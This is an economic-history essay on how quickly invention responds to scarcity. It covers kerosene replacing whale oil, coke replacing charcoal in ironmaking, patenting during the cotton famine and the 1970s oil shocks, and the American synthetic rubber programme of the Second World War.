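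Demand was also rising, much of it for lubricants. The 1860 census reported that each spindle in a textile mill used about half a gallon of sperm oil a year. At that rate, New England's cotton mills alone could have used all the sperm oil that stayed in the country in the early 1850s. Very little was left for lamps. Demand outgrew supply, and the main limit on supply was probably the number of sailors.

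### What Americans burned in the 1850s

Davis and colleagues collected census figures on the value of American output of the main competing products. Some of these products were used to lubricate machinery as well as to light homes.

| Product | 1850 | 1860 |
|---|---|---|
| Refined sperm, whale and fish oil | $7.8 million | $6.1 million |
| Gas for lighting | $1.9 million | $12.0 million |
| Coal oil, including kerosene | none | $6.4 million |
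| Camphene and burning fluid | not listed | $2.6 million |
| Lard oil and other animal oils | $1.6 million | $2.6 million |

Excluding camphene, whale and fish oils fell from 67 percent of the home market to 21 percent in ten years. Most of the growth came from known substitutes. Baltimore had chartered a gas company in 1816, but gas spread slowly until 1846. That year the United States cut the duty on British cannel coal, which gave a cleaner gas, from $1.75 a ton to 40 cents. The New York Gas Company switched to this coal in 1849 and eventually lowered its gas price from 70 cents per hundred cubic feet to 40. The whaling port of New Bedford had a gasworks by 1853, and its first two local presidents came from whaling families. Whalers probably lost many of their city customers because of the tariff cut, which had nothing to do with whales.

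Lard oil and camphene owed more to the price of whale oil. In the late 1830s, soap makers in Cincinnati found a way to turn lard into an oil that flowed easily in a lamp. Camphene, or redistilled turpentine, entered the lamp market in the same decade. It burned brightly and without smell, but it sometimes exploded. Turpentine cost more than whale oil before 1850 and less afterwards.

People at the time linked the high price of whale oil to the spread of substitutes. In January 1851 the whalers' trade newspaper, the *Whalemen's Shipping List*, said high prices had "forced many substitutes into the market". *Artificial Illumination*, a nineteenth-century Scientific American article, attributed the popularity of burning fluid, a mixture of turpentine and alcohol, to the high price of sperm oil. This is good evidence that expensive whale oil helped its competitors, but several of them had already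 been on sale for years.

### From coal oil to petroleum

The case that scarcity forced an invention is stronger for kerosene. Abraham Gesner, a Canadian geologist, distilled it from coal. Most accounts date his first public demonstration to 1846, and he patented the product in the United States in 1854.

The American whale oil catch of 1852 was only about a quarter of the previous year's, and the supply of hogs for lard also failed. The historian Arnold Daum, whom Davis and colleagues quote, writes that the U.S. Chemical Manufacturing Company set out to make a lubricant from coal because animal and vegetable lubricants were scarce. Davis and colleagues doubt that a single bad year made much difference, but find it reasonable to think that the state of the market drew inventors to lubricants. Coal oil was an inadequate lubricant unless mixed with sperm or whale oil, but the search for a lubricant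 had produced an excellent lamp oil, cheaper than whale oil and much safer than camphene.

By 1860 coal oil was earning more than refined whale oil. In July 1861 the *Whalemen's Shipping List* reported that New Bedford's whaling business had shrunk by about a third in three years, and that oil costing 60 cents to produce now sold for 40.

Edwin Drake struck oil at Titusville, Pennsylvania, in August 1859, after whale oil had lost most of its market share. His backers had learned from a Yale professor that petroleum could yield kerosene, according to the American Oil & Gas Historical Society. The magazine Financial History (2021) argues that the drillers knew they could make a cheap lamp fuel and cared little whether whale oil was scarce. In its second year the petroleum industry produced more than 13 million gallons, as much as American whalers had landed in their best year. The average wholesale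 price of refined petroleum in Philadelphia fell from 55 cents a gallon in the 1860s to 19 cents in the 1870s and 8 cents in the 1880s.

The last of those prices is about a third of whale oil's lowest price of the nineteenth century, 25 cents in 1832 (in 1880 dollars). By Hicks's test, petroleum would have been profitable even if whale oil had never become more expensive. But the high price of whale oil helped the coal-oil makers build a business, and Drake's successors could use what those makers had learned about refining and sell to the customers they had found. Without that start, petroleum would probably still have replaced whale oil, but somewhat later.

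A wartime tax on alcohol and the Civil War itself help to explain why kerosene so completely beat another competitor, camphene. Both fuels cost about 50 cents a gallon when the war began, and lamp users often burned camphene mixed with alcohol. In 1862 the federal government began taxing alcohol at 20 cents a proof gallon (a gallon that is half alcohol), and the rate reached $2 by the end of the war, according to Financial History. A gallon of nearly pure alcohol counts as almost two proof gallons, so the tax on it was by then several times what a gallon of the lamp fluid had cost before the tax. The tax on kerosene was 10 cents a gallon, according to the University of Houston. Camphene was made from turpentine, and the war cut off supplies from the pine forests of the South, as Bill Kovarik of Radford University points out in a letter that PBS published. The tax and the war cannot explain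 why whale oil lost its market, because most of that loss came before 1860.

### Petroleum and the whales

In *Why Petroleum Did Not Save the Whales* (Socius, 2017), the sociologist Richard York disputed the popular claim that petroleum saved them. According to an account of his argument on the website Resilience, crews on sailing ships killed about 300,000 sperm whales between 1712 and 1899. Industrial fleets killed as many between 1900 and mid-1962, and as many again by 1972. Robert Rocha and two colleagues estimated that the industry killed 2.9 million whales of all species in the twentieth century, more than two million of them in the Southern Hemisphere, Scientific American reported.

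Fossil fuels made this possible. The Norwegian whaler Svend Foyn introduced steam-powered catching boats and in 1872 patented a harpoon with a grenade in it, which let his crews kill fast species that sailing ships could seldom catch. Later, factory ships processed whales at sea. Manufacturers also found new uses for the oil, including margarine. York concludes that producers use new technology to sell more, and that a substitute may not reduce the use of the old resource unless somebody restricts that use.

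Messinger and Trembath reply in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice* that the later catches went mainly into lubricants, margarine and other products, so gas and kerosene had displaced whale oil from lighting. They add that chemists had replaced sperm oil in lubricants before governments stopped the hunt. A chemist at Gulf Oil patented a treatment for natural and synthetic sperm oil in 1939, and by 1971 some suppliers reported that their replacements matched sperm oil in performance and price. The United States passed its Marine Mammal Protection Act in 1972, and the international ban followed in the 1980s. This timing gives their claim some support, but manufacturers in 1971 may well have been preparing for a ban they expected. The two sides barely disagree that kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps and that whalers eventually found other customers.

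### Why ironmasters waited for coke

To make iron, a smelter heats ore, mostly iron oxide, with carbon. The carbon combines with the oxygen and leaves the metal behind. Because the fuel touches the ore, the sulphur in raw coal would spoil the iron, so ironmasters used charcoal, which contained few impurities. Several people tried coal in the seventeenth century and failed, according to Munro's economic history lecture notes, *The Revolution in Metallurgy* (2012). Darby succeeded at Coalbrookdale, in Shropshire, by first baking the coal into coke.

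Hardly anyone followed Darby at first. From the 1720s through the 1740s, English ironmasters built 22 charcoal furnaces, closed 25, and built no coke furnaces. Between 1750 and 1770, they built 27 coke furnaces and closed 25 charcoal ones.

The economic historian Charles Hyde explained the delay in 1977 by comparing costs. As Munro summarises the argument, Darby's furnaces at first made pig iron for about £7 a ton, while some charcoal furnaces made it for £5 or £6. Darby's works got the cost below £5 by the 1730s, but coke iron contained more silicon, which made it more expensive to turn into wrought iron. Forges made wrought iron by burning the carbon and other impurities out of pig iron, and it accounted for between 80 and 90 percent of demand. Silicon did improve cast iron, making it smoother with fewer cracks, and Darby advertised the quality of his castings.

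Existing furnaces caused a further delay. Suppose an ironmaster has already paid for a charcoal furnace that costs £5 to run for each ton of iron. Replacing it makes sense only if a new coke furnace can produce a ton for less than £5, including construction. Hyde thought new coke furnaces met this condition in the 1750s, as coke became cheaper and charcoal more expensive.

King (2011), in *The choice of fuel in the eighteenth-century iron industry*, re-examined the Coalbrookdale accounts and agreed with Hyde about pig iron but not about refining. King found that forges had overcome any technical difficulty with coke iron before 1728, and that Coalbrookdale's own forge was merely small and inefficient. In his account, Russian imports depressed the iron trade in the 1730s, and new furnaces appeared in Shropshire after Sweden raised its prices from 1747. If so, the timing of coke's spread depended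 more on the price of foreign iron than on the price of wood.

Munro's price indexes, set here to 100 in the 1580s, give King some support.

| Decade | Charcoal | Coal | Consumer goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1581–90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1631–40 | 139 | 129 | 164 |
| 1701–10 | 286 | 195 | 177 |
| 1751–60 | 317 | 216 | 186 |
| 1781–90 | 332 | 244 | 247 |

Charcoal became much more expensive relative to coal in the second half of the seventeenth century, before Darby's success. During the following fifty years, when almost nobody copied him, both prices rose by 11 percent. But the coal prices come from Cambridge and Westminster, so they include the cost of carrying coal a long way. Munro believes that coke became cheaper at the ironworks as steam engines pumped water out of the mines. If so, Hyde's explanation could still be right.

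Coke's advantage grew once ironmasters had better equipment. Coke needed a stronger blast of air than charcoal did, and in about 1760 the engineer John Smeaton supplied it by replacing bellows with piston pumps. In 1776 James Watt's steam engine began to drive such pumps at an ironworks in Shropshire and cut coke use there by a third. Coke furnaces could also be much larger, because charcoal crumbled under its own weight in any furnace taller than about 25 feet. Average output per furnace rose from about 350 tonnes a year in the 1750s to 1,500 by 1815.

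Forges still needed a cheap way to refine all this iron. The navy, worried that an enemy could cut off supplies of Swedish and Russian iron, commissioned engineers to find one. That worry led to Henry Cort's method of 1783, which was to stir melted iron in a coke-fired furnace that kept it apart from the fuel. The method spread in the 1790s.

Coke probably overtook charcoal around 1770 or in the decade after, though the date has to be estimated from counts of furnaces. The historian George Hammersley counted 49 furnace sites occupied in the 1740s. Twenty-five charcoal furnaces closed between 1750 and 1770, which would leave about 24, slightly fewer than the number of coke furnaces built in those years. The counts may not cover exactly the same area.

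### Was Britain short of wood?

T. S. Ashton, writing in 1924, and later John Nef argued that expensive wood had crippled the English iron industry by the middle of the seventeenth century. Several historians, including Hammersley in 1973, rejected this. Ironmasters burned young wood, which they could grow themselves, and larger furnaces offset some of the rise in fuel costs. In *The Production of the Iron Industry*, a chapter of his thesis, King calls the idea that charcoal ran out misconceived, because charcoal is renewable. He also notes that the supposed collapse in output rested on a greatly exaggerated count of ironworks from 1612. Furnace sites fell from 89 in the 1600s to 49 in the 1740s, but the remaining furnaces were bigger. Munro quotes estimates that pig iron output rose from 15,200 tons a year in the 1580s to 27,500 in the 1730s.

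Munro agrees that there was no national timber famine, but thinks the critics went too far. Charcoal made up 71 percent of the cost of pig iron in about 1720. Imports of bar iron rose from 1,700 tons a year in the 1580s to 34,600 in the 1730s, when they supplied more than half of English consumption. Swedish iron sold well even though export and import duties made up £5.50 of its £15.20 price. The imports suggest that English ironmasters could not expand cheaply, but they don't prove that England was short of wood, because Sweden had better ore and cheaper labour as well as more wood.

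The two sides partly answer different questions. Woodland grows back, so ironmasters could have burned charcoal indefinitely. But charcoal broke up on long journeys, so each furnace depended on the woods around it, and making more iron meant paying more for wood or building furnaces in more remote places. Charcoal was expensive in England, especially in some regions, but there was no general shortage.

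Ironmasters' response to an emergency supports this reading. According to King, an embargo on trade with Sweden in about 1718 encouraged them to build new ironworks. Darby's method was about nine years old by then, but his was the only coke furnace in operation over the following decades, so the new works must have relied on charcoal. Ironmasters could evidently get enough wood when iron was expensive enough. A survey from the early 1790s does list some charcoal furnaces as having shut down after 1750, and attributes the closures to either a "want of wood" or competition from coke, but King warns that several of them had probably closed much earlier.

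### How long each replacement took

Neither story has a single public warning like Crookes's address on nitrate, so the table begins with the rise in prices.

| | Kerosene | Coke |
|---|---|---|
| Prices begin to rise | Early 1840s | Mid-1600s |
| Start of serious research | 1840s | 1600s |
| Laboratory proof | About 1846 | 1709 |
| First commercial plant | Mid-1850s | 1709 |
| Crossover | By 1860 | About 1770–80 |
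| *Lag, proof to crossover* | About 14 years | 60 to 70 years |

Most of the difference probably comes from what buyers had to replace. A household could switch to kerosene by buying a lamp and some fuel, while an ironmaster switching to coke had to build a furnace and find forges that would take the iron. Coke also had a weaker price advantage at first. Coke's long lag mainly shows how long a working invention can go unused while the old method remains competitive, and is a poor guide to how fast inventors could have worked under pressure.

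Kerosene is a better guide to how quickly technology develops when prices rise, although Gesner began his work before whale oil prices peaked. Petroleum grew even faster after 1859. High prices can pay for drilling, but that growth also depended on a large deposit that drillers could reach with simple equipment.

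## How quickly do inventors respond when an input becomes expensive?

Histories of single inventions, like those of ammonia and kerosene, leave it unclear what inventors would have done without the shortage. Economists have tried to address this by counting patents before and after a sudden change in supply or price. *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2014) does this for British textile machinery during the American Civil War, and *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 2002) does it for American energy technology around the oil shocks of the 1970s.

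Inventors responded quickly in both studies. British inventors filed more relevant patents in the first year of the war, and American inventors did about half of their eventual extra patenting within four years of a rise in energy prices. But it takes much more work to get a patented invention into factories, and many of these patents were for improvements to existing machines.

### Which input do inventors try to improve?

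Hicks expected inventors to economise on whatever had become expensive. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) showed that a second force can work against this. An invention that gets more out of each ton of a material is worth more when the material is expensive (the price effect) and when industry uses a lot of it (the market size effect). A shortage raises the price but reduces the number of tons in use, so its overall effect on inventors depends on which changes more.

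That in turn depends on how easily buyers can switch. Suppose industry uses a scarce input and a more plentiful one, and let Z and L be the quantities of each. The elasticity of substitution, s, is roughly the percentage by which buyers cut their use of the scarce input, relative to the plentiful one, when its relative price rises by 1 percent. Below 1, switching is hard, and above 1 it is easy. With existing technology held fixed, the reward for improving the scarce input, relative to the reward for improving the plentiful one, is proportional to

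(Z/L)^((s − 1)/s)

In the formula, the relative reward follows relative spending. If Z/L halves, the relative price of the scarce input rises by a factor of 2^(1/s). Buyers pay that price on half the relative quantity, so relative spending is multiplied by 2^(1/s)/2.

| Elasticity of substitution (s) | Relative price of the scarce input after Z/L halves | Relative reward for improving it |
|---|---|---|
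| 0.25 | 16 times as high | 8 times as high |
| 0.5 | 4 times as high | 2 times as high |
| 1 | 2 times as high | unchanged |
| 2 | 1.41 times as high | 0.71 times as high |

Suppose the pizzeria owner uses both mozzarella and provolone, and the supply of mozzarella halves relative to provolone. If customers insist on mozzarella (s = 0.5), its relative price quadruples and the mozzarella bill doubles relative to the provolone bill. The owner now has twice as much reason to find ways to waste less mozzarella. If customers hardly care (s = 2), the relative price rises by only 41 percent, because the owner puts provolone on most of the pizzas. The mozzarella bill shrinks relative to the provolone bill, and the owner would gain more from finding a way to keep provolone from going greasy in the oven.

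So when switching is easy, a shortage can encourage inventors to improve the abundant replacement and neglect the scarce material. Someone who looked only for new ways to use less mozzarella might conclude that the shortage had no effect on invention.

The formula is a limited guide to history because it compares rewards without showing how long the work will take. It also assumes that both inputs are already in use, so it cannot predict when somebody will invent a third.

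### The cotton famine

In 1860 Britain bought 77 percent of its raw cotton from the United States and 17 percent from India. The cotton industry employed about 457,000 people in England and Wales, almost a tenth of manufacturing workers there. When the American Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded the Southern ports, ineffectively at first but with growing success. In the shortage that followed, known as the Lancashire cotton famine, British cotton output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or had their hours cut.

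Indian cotton was a known substitute, but a poor one. Its small seeds clung to the fibre. The saw gins that removed seeds from American cotton tended to cut Indian fibres to pieces, and the churka, the hand-operated device Indians used, was slow and often did the job badly. The plants were leafy, so pickers gathered a lot of leaf with the cotton. Middlemen added dirt or salt water to make it heavier, and exporters then pressed it so tightly for the long voyage that the mills had trouble opening it.

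The economist Douglas Irwin estimates the elasticity of substitution between Indian and American cotton at 1.96. Hanlon's estimates are above 5.5, though he had too few years of data to be precise. Both are well above 1, so Acemoglu's theory predicts that inventors would turn to Indian cotton as it became abundant relative to American.

Hanlon tested this with British patent applications from 1855 to 1876. He picked out the machines that dealt with the worst faults of Indian cotton:

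- gins;
- openers and scutchers, which beat the cotton loose and knock out dirt;
- devices for removing dirt in carding machines, which separate and clean the fibres.

For comparison, he used 19 other groups of preparation and spinning technology, such as spindles and rollers. If the war had merely given textile inventors more free time, patents should have risen in all 22 groups.

Patents rose sharply only in the groups that mattered for Indian cotton. These groups made up about 4 to 6 percent of the patents before the American Civil War. Their share passed 15 percent during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back at 6 percent by 1867. Compared with the other groups, patents for the Indian-cotton machines roughly tripled. The numbers are small. Hanlon's (2015) *Supplement to "Necessity is the Mother of Invention"* counts only 122 gin patents in the whole 22 years and 53 for removing dirt in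 carding. To check that the rise was not a fluke, Hanlon tried all 1,540 ways of choosing three of the 22 groups and almost never got a rise as large.

Inventors improved the simplest machines first. Patents for removing dirt in carding machines increased earliest, those for openers and scutchers peaked in 1862–63, and those for gins in 1863–64. An engineer could often improve a carding machine by changing one part. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker in Bolton, took orders during the war to alter at least 1,085 carding machines already in use, after taking none in the five months before it. Improving a gin often meant building an entirely new machine, and British firms had little experience with gins because American planters bought American ones. Dobson & Barlow seems to have made none before the war. It began selling them in 1862 and used four designs in four years. It introduced one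 of these in December 1863, a month after filing a gin patent.

A patent is only a claim to an idea, and its owner may never build anything. Those order books help address this objection. Hanlon also looked at patents whose owners paid £50 to renew them after three years, which fewer than 18 percent did. These patents rose at least as much as patents in general, although the result is not statistically significant at the usual level on his most cautious test.

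The best evidence that the machines worked is the fall in waste. Hanlon estimates that in 1862 the mills lost 22 percent of the weight of Indian cotton as waste, compared with 9.6 percent for other cotton. By 1866–68 the loss on Indian cotton had fallen to between 15.5 and 17.9 percent. He reached these figures by attributing the whole jump in waste between 1860 and 1862 to the switch to Indian cotton. Some of the later improvement may also have come from workers getting used to the material.

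As Indian cotton became more plentiful relative to American cotton, its relative price at first fell, as expected, and by early 1862 it was at its lowest in two decades of data. It began to recover in October 1862, eighteen months after the war started, and returned to its pre-war level in 1863. This recovery was unusual because India's share of British cotton imports had risen from 17 percent in 1860 to 74 percent in 1862.

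Acemoglu's model allows for this. Better machines make buyers willing to pay more for the input that the machines use. Once inventors have had time to respond fully, this extra demand offsets the extra supply if s is about 2. If s is above 2, the relative price ends up higher than it started.

Brazilian and Egyptian cotton also became more plentiful relative to American cotton, but these suppliers were too small to interest inventors, and their relative prices mostly stayed low. This comparison makes it likely that the new machines raised the price of Indian cotton. October 1862 is suspiciously early, though, because gin patents had not yet peaked. Hanlon replies that many improvements to the other machines were already available and that merchants, who could store cotton for up to a year, knew more were coming. That is plausible, but it means the eighteen months partly measure merchants'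 expectations.

The mills switched to a known substitute, Indian cotton, and inventors adapted existing machines to suit it, so this episode does not show how long it takes to invent a replacement. Indian cotton had overtaken American in British imports by 1862, a year before the patents peaked. One of the gins that Dobson & Barlow sold, the Macarthy, was a type that its American inventor had patented in 1840. These adaptations did not end the famine. Until 1865, British mills used much less cotton than before, and their output recovered almost as soon as the war ended.

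Hanlon also concedes that engineers may have learned by making and selling more machines for Indian cotton, rather than by pursuing the higher reward that Acemoglu describes. The difference matters for forecasting because engineers can learn this way only if there is already a substitute to practise on. In the case of ammonia, there was none until Haber and Le Rossignol made some.

The expectation that cotton would stay expensive probably also encouraged inventors. Many people in Britain thought that the South could not grow as much cotton without slavery. In August 1862 *The Economist* predicted that Southern production would be smaller and costlier for some time "and perhaps for ever". If inventors are as wary of temporary price changes as Tilton's tin users were, far fewer might have responded had everyone expected the war to end by Christmas.

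### The oil shocks

Energy is closer to the other end of the table. A factory with a given boiler needs about the same amount of fuel whatever the fuel costs. *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) found that capital and labour are very poor substitutes for energy in the United States in the short run. Under these conditions, Acemoglu's formula predicts that the reward for saving energy rises sharply when energy becomes scarce.

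Oil prices jumped in 1973–74 and again in 1979–80, and Hassler and colleagues estimate that energy-saving technology took off when the first shock hit. They inferred this from national data on output and energy use. If companies can hardly substitute other inputs for energy, almost any lasting fall in the energy used per dollar of output looks like better technology. Some of the fall may instead have come from people turning down thermostats or heavy industry moving abroad.

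Patents give a more direct view of what inventors were doing. Popp studied American patents from 1970 to 1994 in 11 fields, some for new sources of energy and some for using less of it. The response in solar energy was spectacular:

| Year of application | Solar energy patents |
|---|---|
| 1972 | 10 |
| 1973 | 36 |
| 1974 | 104 |
| 1975 | 218 |

Arab producers did not begin their oil embargo until October 1973, so some of the first year's increase probably had another cause.

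Solar energy was also exceptional. Across all 11 fields, Popp estimated a long-run elasticity of 0.354, which means that a 10 percent rise in energy prices eventually increases patenting by about 3.5 percent. Even a doubling of energy prices would increase it by only about 28 percent. Popp measured patenting as each field's share of all American patent applications, so that changes in patent law or in the general enthusiasm for patenting would not distort the result.

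To measure the speed of the response, he assumed that inventors forecast energy prices from past prices, and that each year's price counts 0.829 times as much as the next year's. If prices rise and stay high, 17 percent of the full effect on patenting comes in the first year, about 61 percent by the end of the fifth, and 85 percent by the end of the tenth.

The formula in Popp's *Lessons From Patents* (2003) implies that half of the effect arrives within 3.7 years and that the mean lag is just under 4.9 years. The paper gives the mean as 3.71 years and the median as 4.86, but Popp seems to have swapped the two.

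Studies of other countries and periods give similar answers. Ley, Stucki and Woerter examined industries in 18 wealthy countries over 30 years and found that when energy prices averaged 10 percent higher over the previous five years, inventors filed 3.4 percent more patents for environmentally friendly technology. Climate policies also make fossil fuels less attractive, and *The Impact of Environmental Policy on Clean Innovation* (Eugster, 2021) found that patenting generally responded to them within two or three years.

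Inventors may have responded so quickly because they already knew how to make many of the devices they patented. Popp (1999) suspected this in an earlier draft of *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, after noticing that patents for new energy sources followed the current price especially closely. He thought people took the ideas "off the shelf" once energy was expensive enough. Inventors also had good reason to apply early, since legal protection runs from the date of application. If Popp is right, the first wave of patents partly reflects research from before the shortage, just as BASF's wartime expansion relied on what it had learned before the blockade. A short lag of this kind is possible only in a field that already has unused ideas.

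The response also faded while energy was still expensive. Patenting in most of the fields peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices rose until 1981. Popp thinks the best ideas were running out. His evidence is that later inventors were less likely to cite newer energy patents than older ones, even after he adjusted for the number of patents that followed. Falling government support probably doesn't explain the decline, which began under President Carter, when federal support for energy research was at its highest.

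High prices do little if the person who chooses the technology doesn't notice them. In a later review, *Promoting Clean Energy Innovation*, Popp (2019) reports that expensive energy encouraged inventors to work on cars and renewable power but did little for home insulation, where changes to building codes worked better. Builders install insulation, and householders seldom change it afterwards. The builders in Tilton's study were just as indifferent to the tin in plastic pipe.

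Europe's gas crisis of 2022 should eventually provide another test, but it is early to expect a clear result. Popp's estimates imply that only a little over half of the response would have arrived by 2026, and patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing. Gas also became much cheaper in 2023, which would have weakened the incentive before most of the research was finished.

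### Where the extra research came from

Scarcity may redirect inventors without increasing the total amount of invention. If an engineer spent 1975 working on solar panels instead of something else, patents for solar panels don't show the work that was given up.

Patents for preparing and spinning cotton rose as a whole during the wartime cotton famine, so inventors did more than move from spindles to gins. Studies of energy prices suggest that new invention there may partly replace other invention. Popp's review describes a study of the car industry in which a 10 percent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 percent more patents for clean technologies, such as electric and hybrid cars, and 7 percent fewer for conventional engines. Ley and colleagues found that a 10 percent rise in energy prices increased green patents by 3.4 percent but the ratio of green to other patents by 4.8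 percent. Together, those figures would mean that other patents fell by a little over 1 percent, although Ley and colleagues estimated them separately and the difference may be noise.

National data point the same way. *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (2012), an early version of Hassler and colleagues' work, found that when energy-saving technology improved faster over periods of several years, technology that saved capital and labour tended to improve more slowly, as one would expect if both drew on a limited supply of researchers. But many things hurt productivity in the 1970s, and their effects are hard to separate using a few decades of data from a single economy.

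Popp estimated how much this diversion reduces the benefit of a carbon tax. Based on changes in private American research spending between 1972 and 1998, he assumed that half of any new spending on energy research displaces other research. In a climate policy model using this figure, counting the inventions that a carbon tax would encourage raised the tax's net benefit by 8.3 percent. The gain was as high as 43.6 percent when he assumed that energy research displaced nothing, and as low as 2.1 percent when it displaced other research dollar for dollar. The value of induced invention in this model therefore depends most on whether additional researchers are available.

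### From patents to energy savings

Most patents have little commercial value, and the valuable ones can take years to reach customers. Popp's review cites evidence that clean energy inventions take longer to reach the market than inventions in other fields. Government-funded research is slower still. It can take up to ten years to produce a scientific paper, and going from paper to patent may take over a decade more.

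Popp found, however, that the inventions did save fuel in industries that use a lot of energy. For 13 such industries, he estimated that the median patent led to $14.5 million in long-run energy savings, while research spending averaged $2.25 million per patent. He chose industries where large savings were likely, so savings would be lower elsewhere.

Popp also estimated that new technology accounted for about a third of the fall in energy use after a price rise, and that companies achieved the rest by substituting other inputs for energy. This is hard to reconcile with Hassler and colleagues' finding that companies can barely substitute at all in the short run. Part of the disagreement is probably about how to classify the same change. If a company replaces an old furnace with an efficient model that has been on sale for years, Popp's method may well treat this as substitution, while a method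 that allows for almost no substitution has to count it as technology. Popp's division seems more useful for timing inventions, since the efficient furnace had already been invented.

Bolton, Kacperczyk and Wiedemann (2023) examined carbon emissions one, three and five years after companies around the world filed green patents. They found no reduction at the companies that filed the patents, at others in the same sector, in other sectors or across countries. Five years may be too short for a new process to spread through an industry, and a company that becomes more efficient may expand and emit as much as before. York made a similar argument about petroleum and whales. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat a surge in patents as a sign that relief is close.

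Energy use per unit of output was also falling before the oil shocks. According to Shanker and Stern (2018), it has fallen by about 1.2 to 1.5 percent a year over the past century in both the United States and the world, including periods when energy prices stagnated or fell. At that rate it halves in roughly 50 years, even without scarcity. Some of the savings after 1973 would therefore have happened anyway, and only the acceleration can count as a response to the shocks.

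Even a modest acceleration can have a large effect over a long enough period. A 2019 version of *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, by Hassler and colleagues, calculates the long-run share of national income spent on fossil energy. If nobody developed energy-saving technology in response to scarcity, that share would climb towards 100 percent, because companies would have to keep buying energy at any price. If inventors were free to respond, it would level off at a little under 10 percent. People could still face years of very expensive energy before the economy reached that point.

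## How fast did synthetic rubber replace natural rubber in the Second World War?

Patent counts show how soon inventors respond to scarcity, but not how long it takes to build factories once an invention works. With synthetic rubber, we can time invention and factory building separately. Japanese forces captured Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled almost all of Southeast Asia's rubber plantations. According to *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field, 2026), the United States lost 97 percent of its natural rubber supply. By 1944 it was using more synthetic rubber than natural, so the replacement took about two years. But chemists had patented the first synthetic rubber in 1909, 35 years before synthetic use overtook natural.

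### Twenty years of interrupted research

Natural rubber consists of long chains of a small molecule called isoprene. Joining small molecules into chains is called polymerisation. Manufacturers heat the rubber with sulphur, which ties the chains together so that the material springs back into shape. *Synthetic Rubber*, a study for the US Senate (Solo, 1959), credits a nineteenth-century French chemist with making the first rubber from pure isoprene in a laboratory. This rubber had no commercial use because isoprene was expensive and the product was unreliable.

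High rubber prices prompted the first serious attempt to make a synthetic version. Carmakers needed tyres, and most rubber still came from wild trees. The German company Bayer offered its chemists a prize for synthetic rubber in 1906, and Fritz Hofmann patented a version in 1909. Natural rubber passed $2 a pound in 1910. Then new plantations in Southeast Asia came into production, the price fell below $1 by 1913, and Bayer largely gave up.

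The British blockade revived the work during the First World War. Bayer made about 2,400 tons of methyl rubber from a relative of isoprene that it could derive from acetone. The polymer chains took weeks or months to form. The rubber was good enough for the hard casings of submarine batteries, but it decayed in air and made poor tyres that stiffened in the cold. Production stopped soon after the war, when Germany could import natural rubber again.

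The third attempt began after Britain, whose colonies grew most of the world's rubber, started restricting exports in 1922 under the Stevenson plan. By 1925 the price had risen above $1 a pound. The chemical company IG Farben, which had absorbed Bayer, resumed research in about 1926 and patented Buna S in 1929. But Britain had abandoned the restrictions in 1928, and during the Depression natural rubber fell to about 3 cents a pound. IG Farben cut back its research before building a full-scale plant. The work recovered only under the Nazi government, which wanted Germany to be self-sufficient and, from 1934, paid for synthetic rubber regardless of the price of natural rubber.

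Buna S is a styrene-butadiene rubber, made from about three parts butadiene to one part styrene. Butadiene is a close relative of isoprene and forms similar springy chains. The chains have places where sulphur can attach, so tyre makers could process the new rubber with their existing equipment. Styrene makes the rubber tougher, and with carbon black mixed in, it wears well enough for car tyre treads. IG Farben also developed Buna N, which resists oil and suits seals and hoses.

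Chemists worked seriously on the problem for about 14 of the 23 years between Bayer's prize and the Buna S patent. Steady funding would probably have produced a good tyre rubber sooner, but perhaps not nine years sooner. Hofmann's generation did not know that rubber consists of long chains, which chemists came to accept only in the 1920s.

The Soviet chemist Sergei Lebedev found a cheap way to make butadiene, and by 1942 the Soviet Union had been manufacturing synthetic rubber for more than ten years, according to the *Report of the Rubber Survey Committee* (Conant, Compton and Baruch, 1942), which President Roosevelt had commissioned.

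### American delays before Pearl Harbor

In 1930 an army major named Dwight Eisenhower warned that the United States would soon run very short of rubber if a war closed the sea routes to Southeast Asia. He proposed a subsidy for 400,000 acres of guayule, a desert shrub that contains rubber. Field estimates that this acreage would have yielded about 71,400 long tons of rubber a year (a long ton is 1,016 kilograms), or 12 percent of what the country used in 1939. Rubber prices were collapsing, and the government did not act on the proposal.

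The United States could also start from an existing synthetic, Buna S. Standard Oil of New Jersey had acquired the American rights to it through a patent-sharing agreement with IG Farben, although the Germans withheld some of the manufacturing details. Standard Oil first discussed synthetic rubber with military planners in January 1939.

In July 1940 a government committee recommended enough plants to make 100,000 tons a year. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending agencies, reduced this to 40,000 tons in November and shelved the plan in February 1941. His deputy had calculated that the country had enough rubber in sight for three years. Manufacturers replied that substantial production would take 24 to 30 months, and that drawing up plans in advance would save little of that time. Jones's agency revived the 40,000-ton programme in May, but when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in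 December, nobody had started building a butadiene plant.

### The building programme

The government raised its target to 400,000 tons a year in January 1942. By September the goal was 845,000 tons of Buna S alone, which Americans called GR-S. The government spent about $700 million on 51 plants, which private companies ran for a fee. The table combines GR-S output from the polymer-teaching website PSLC with Field's figures for total consumption. The output figure for 1941 is approximate.

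| Year | GR-S output (long tons) | US use of natural and synthetic rubber (long tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 230 | 781,000 |
| 1942 | 3,721 | 394,000 |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 489,000 |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 711,000 |
| 1945 | 756,042 | not listed |

American companies also made smaller amounts of other synthetics, such as neoprene. Solo puts the output of all types in 1943 at 217,235 tons, less than half of that year's rubber use. In 1944, the output of GR-S alone almost equaled total rubber use. Some of it went unused, but synthetic rubber clearly overtook natural rubber in use that year, or at the very end of 1943 on monthly figures.

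The manufacturers' estimate of 24 to 30 months was about right. Before the war reached America, Time's *Production Synthetics for Tires* had also reported a forecast of 24 months, at a cost of $100 million to $200 million. The actual cost was several times higher, partly because the target kept growing.

Forecasts made under pressure were less accurate. Conant and colleagues thought the plants could make 400,000 tons of GR-S in 1943, more than twice what was actually produced, although they warned that a four-month delay could halve their estimate. In December 1942 Jones told Congress that synthetic output would reach a rate of about a million tons a year by the end of 1943, according to the Bay of Plenty Times report *Synthetic Rubber* (1942). GR-S output was still below that level in 1945.

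### Petroleum or alcohol?

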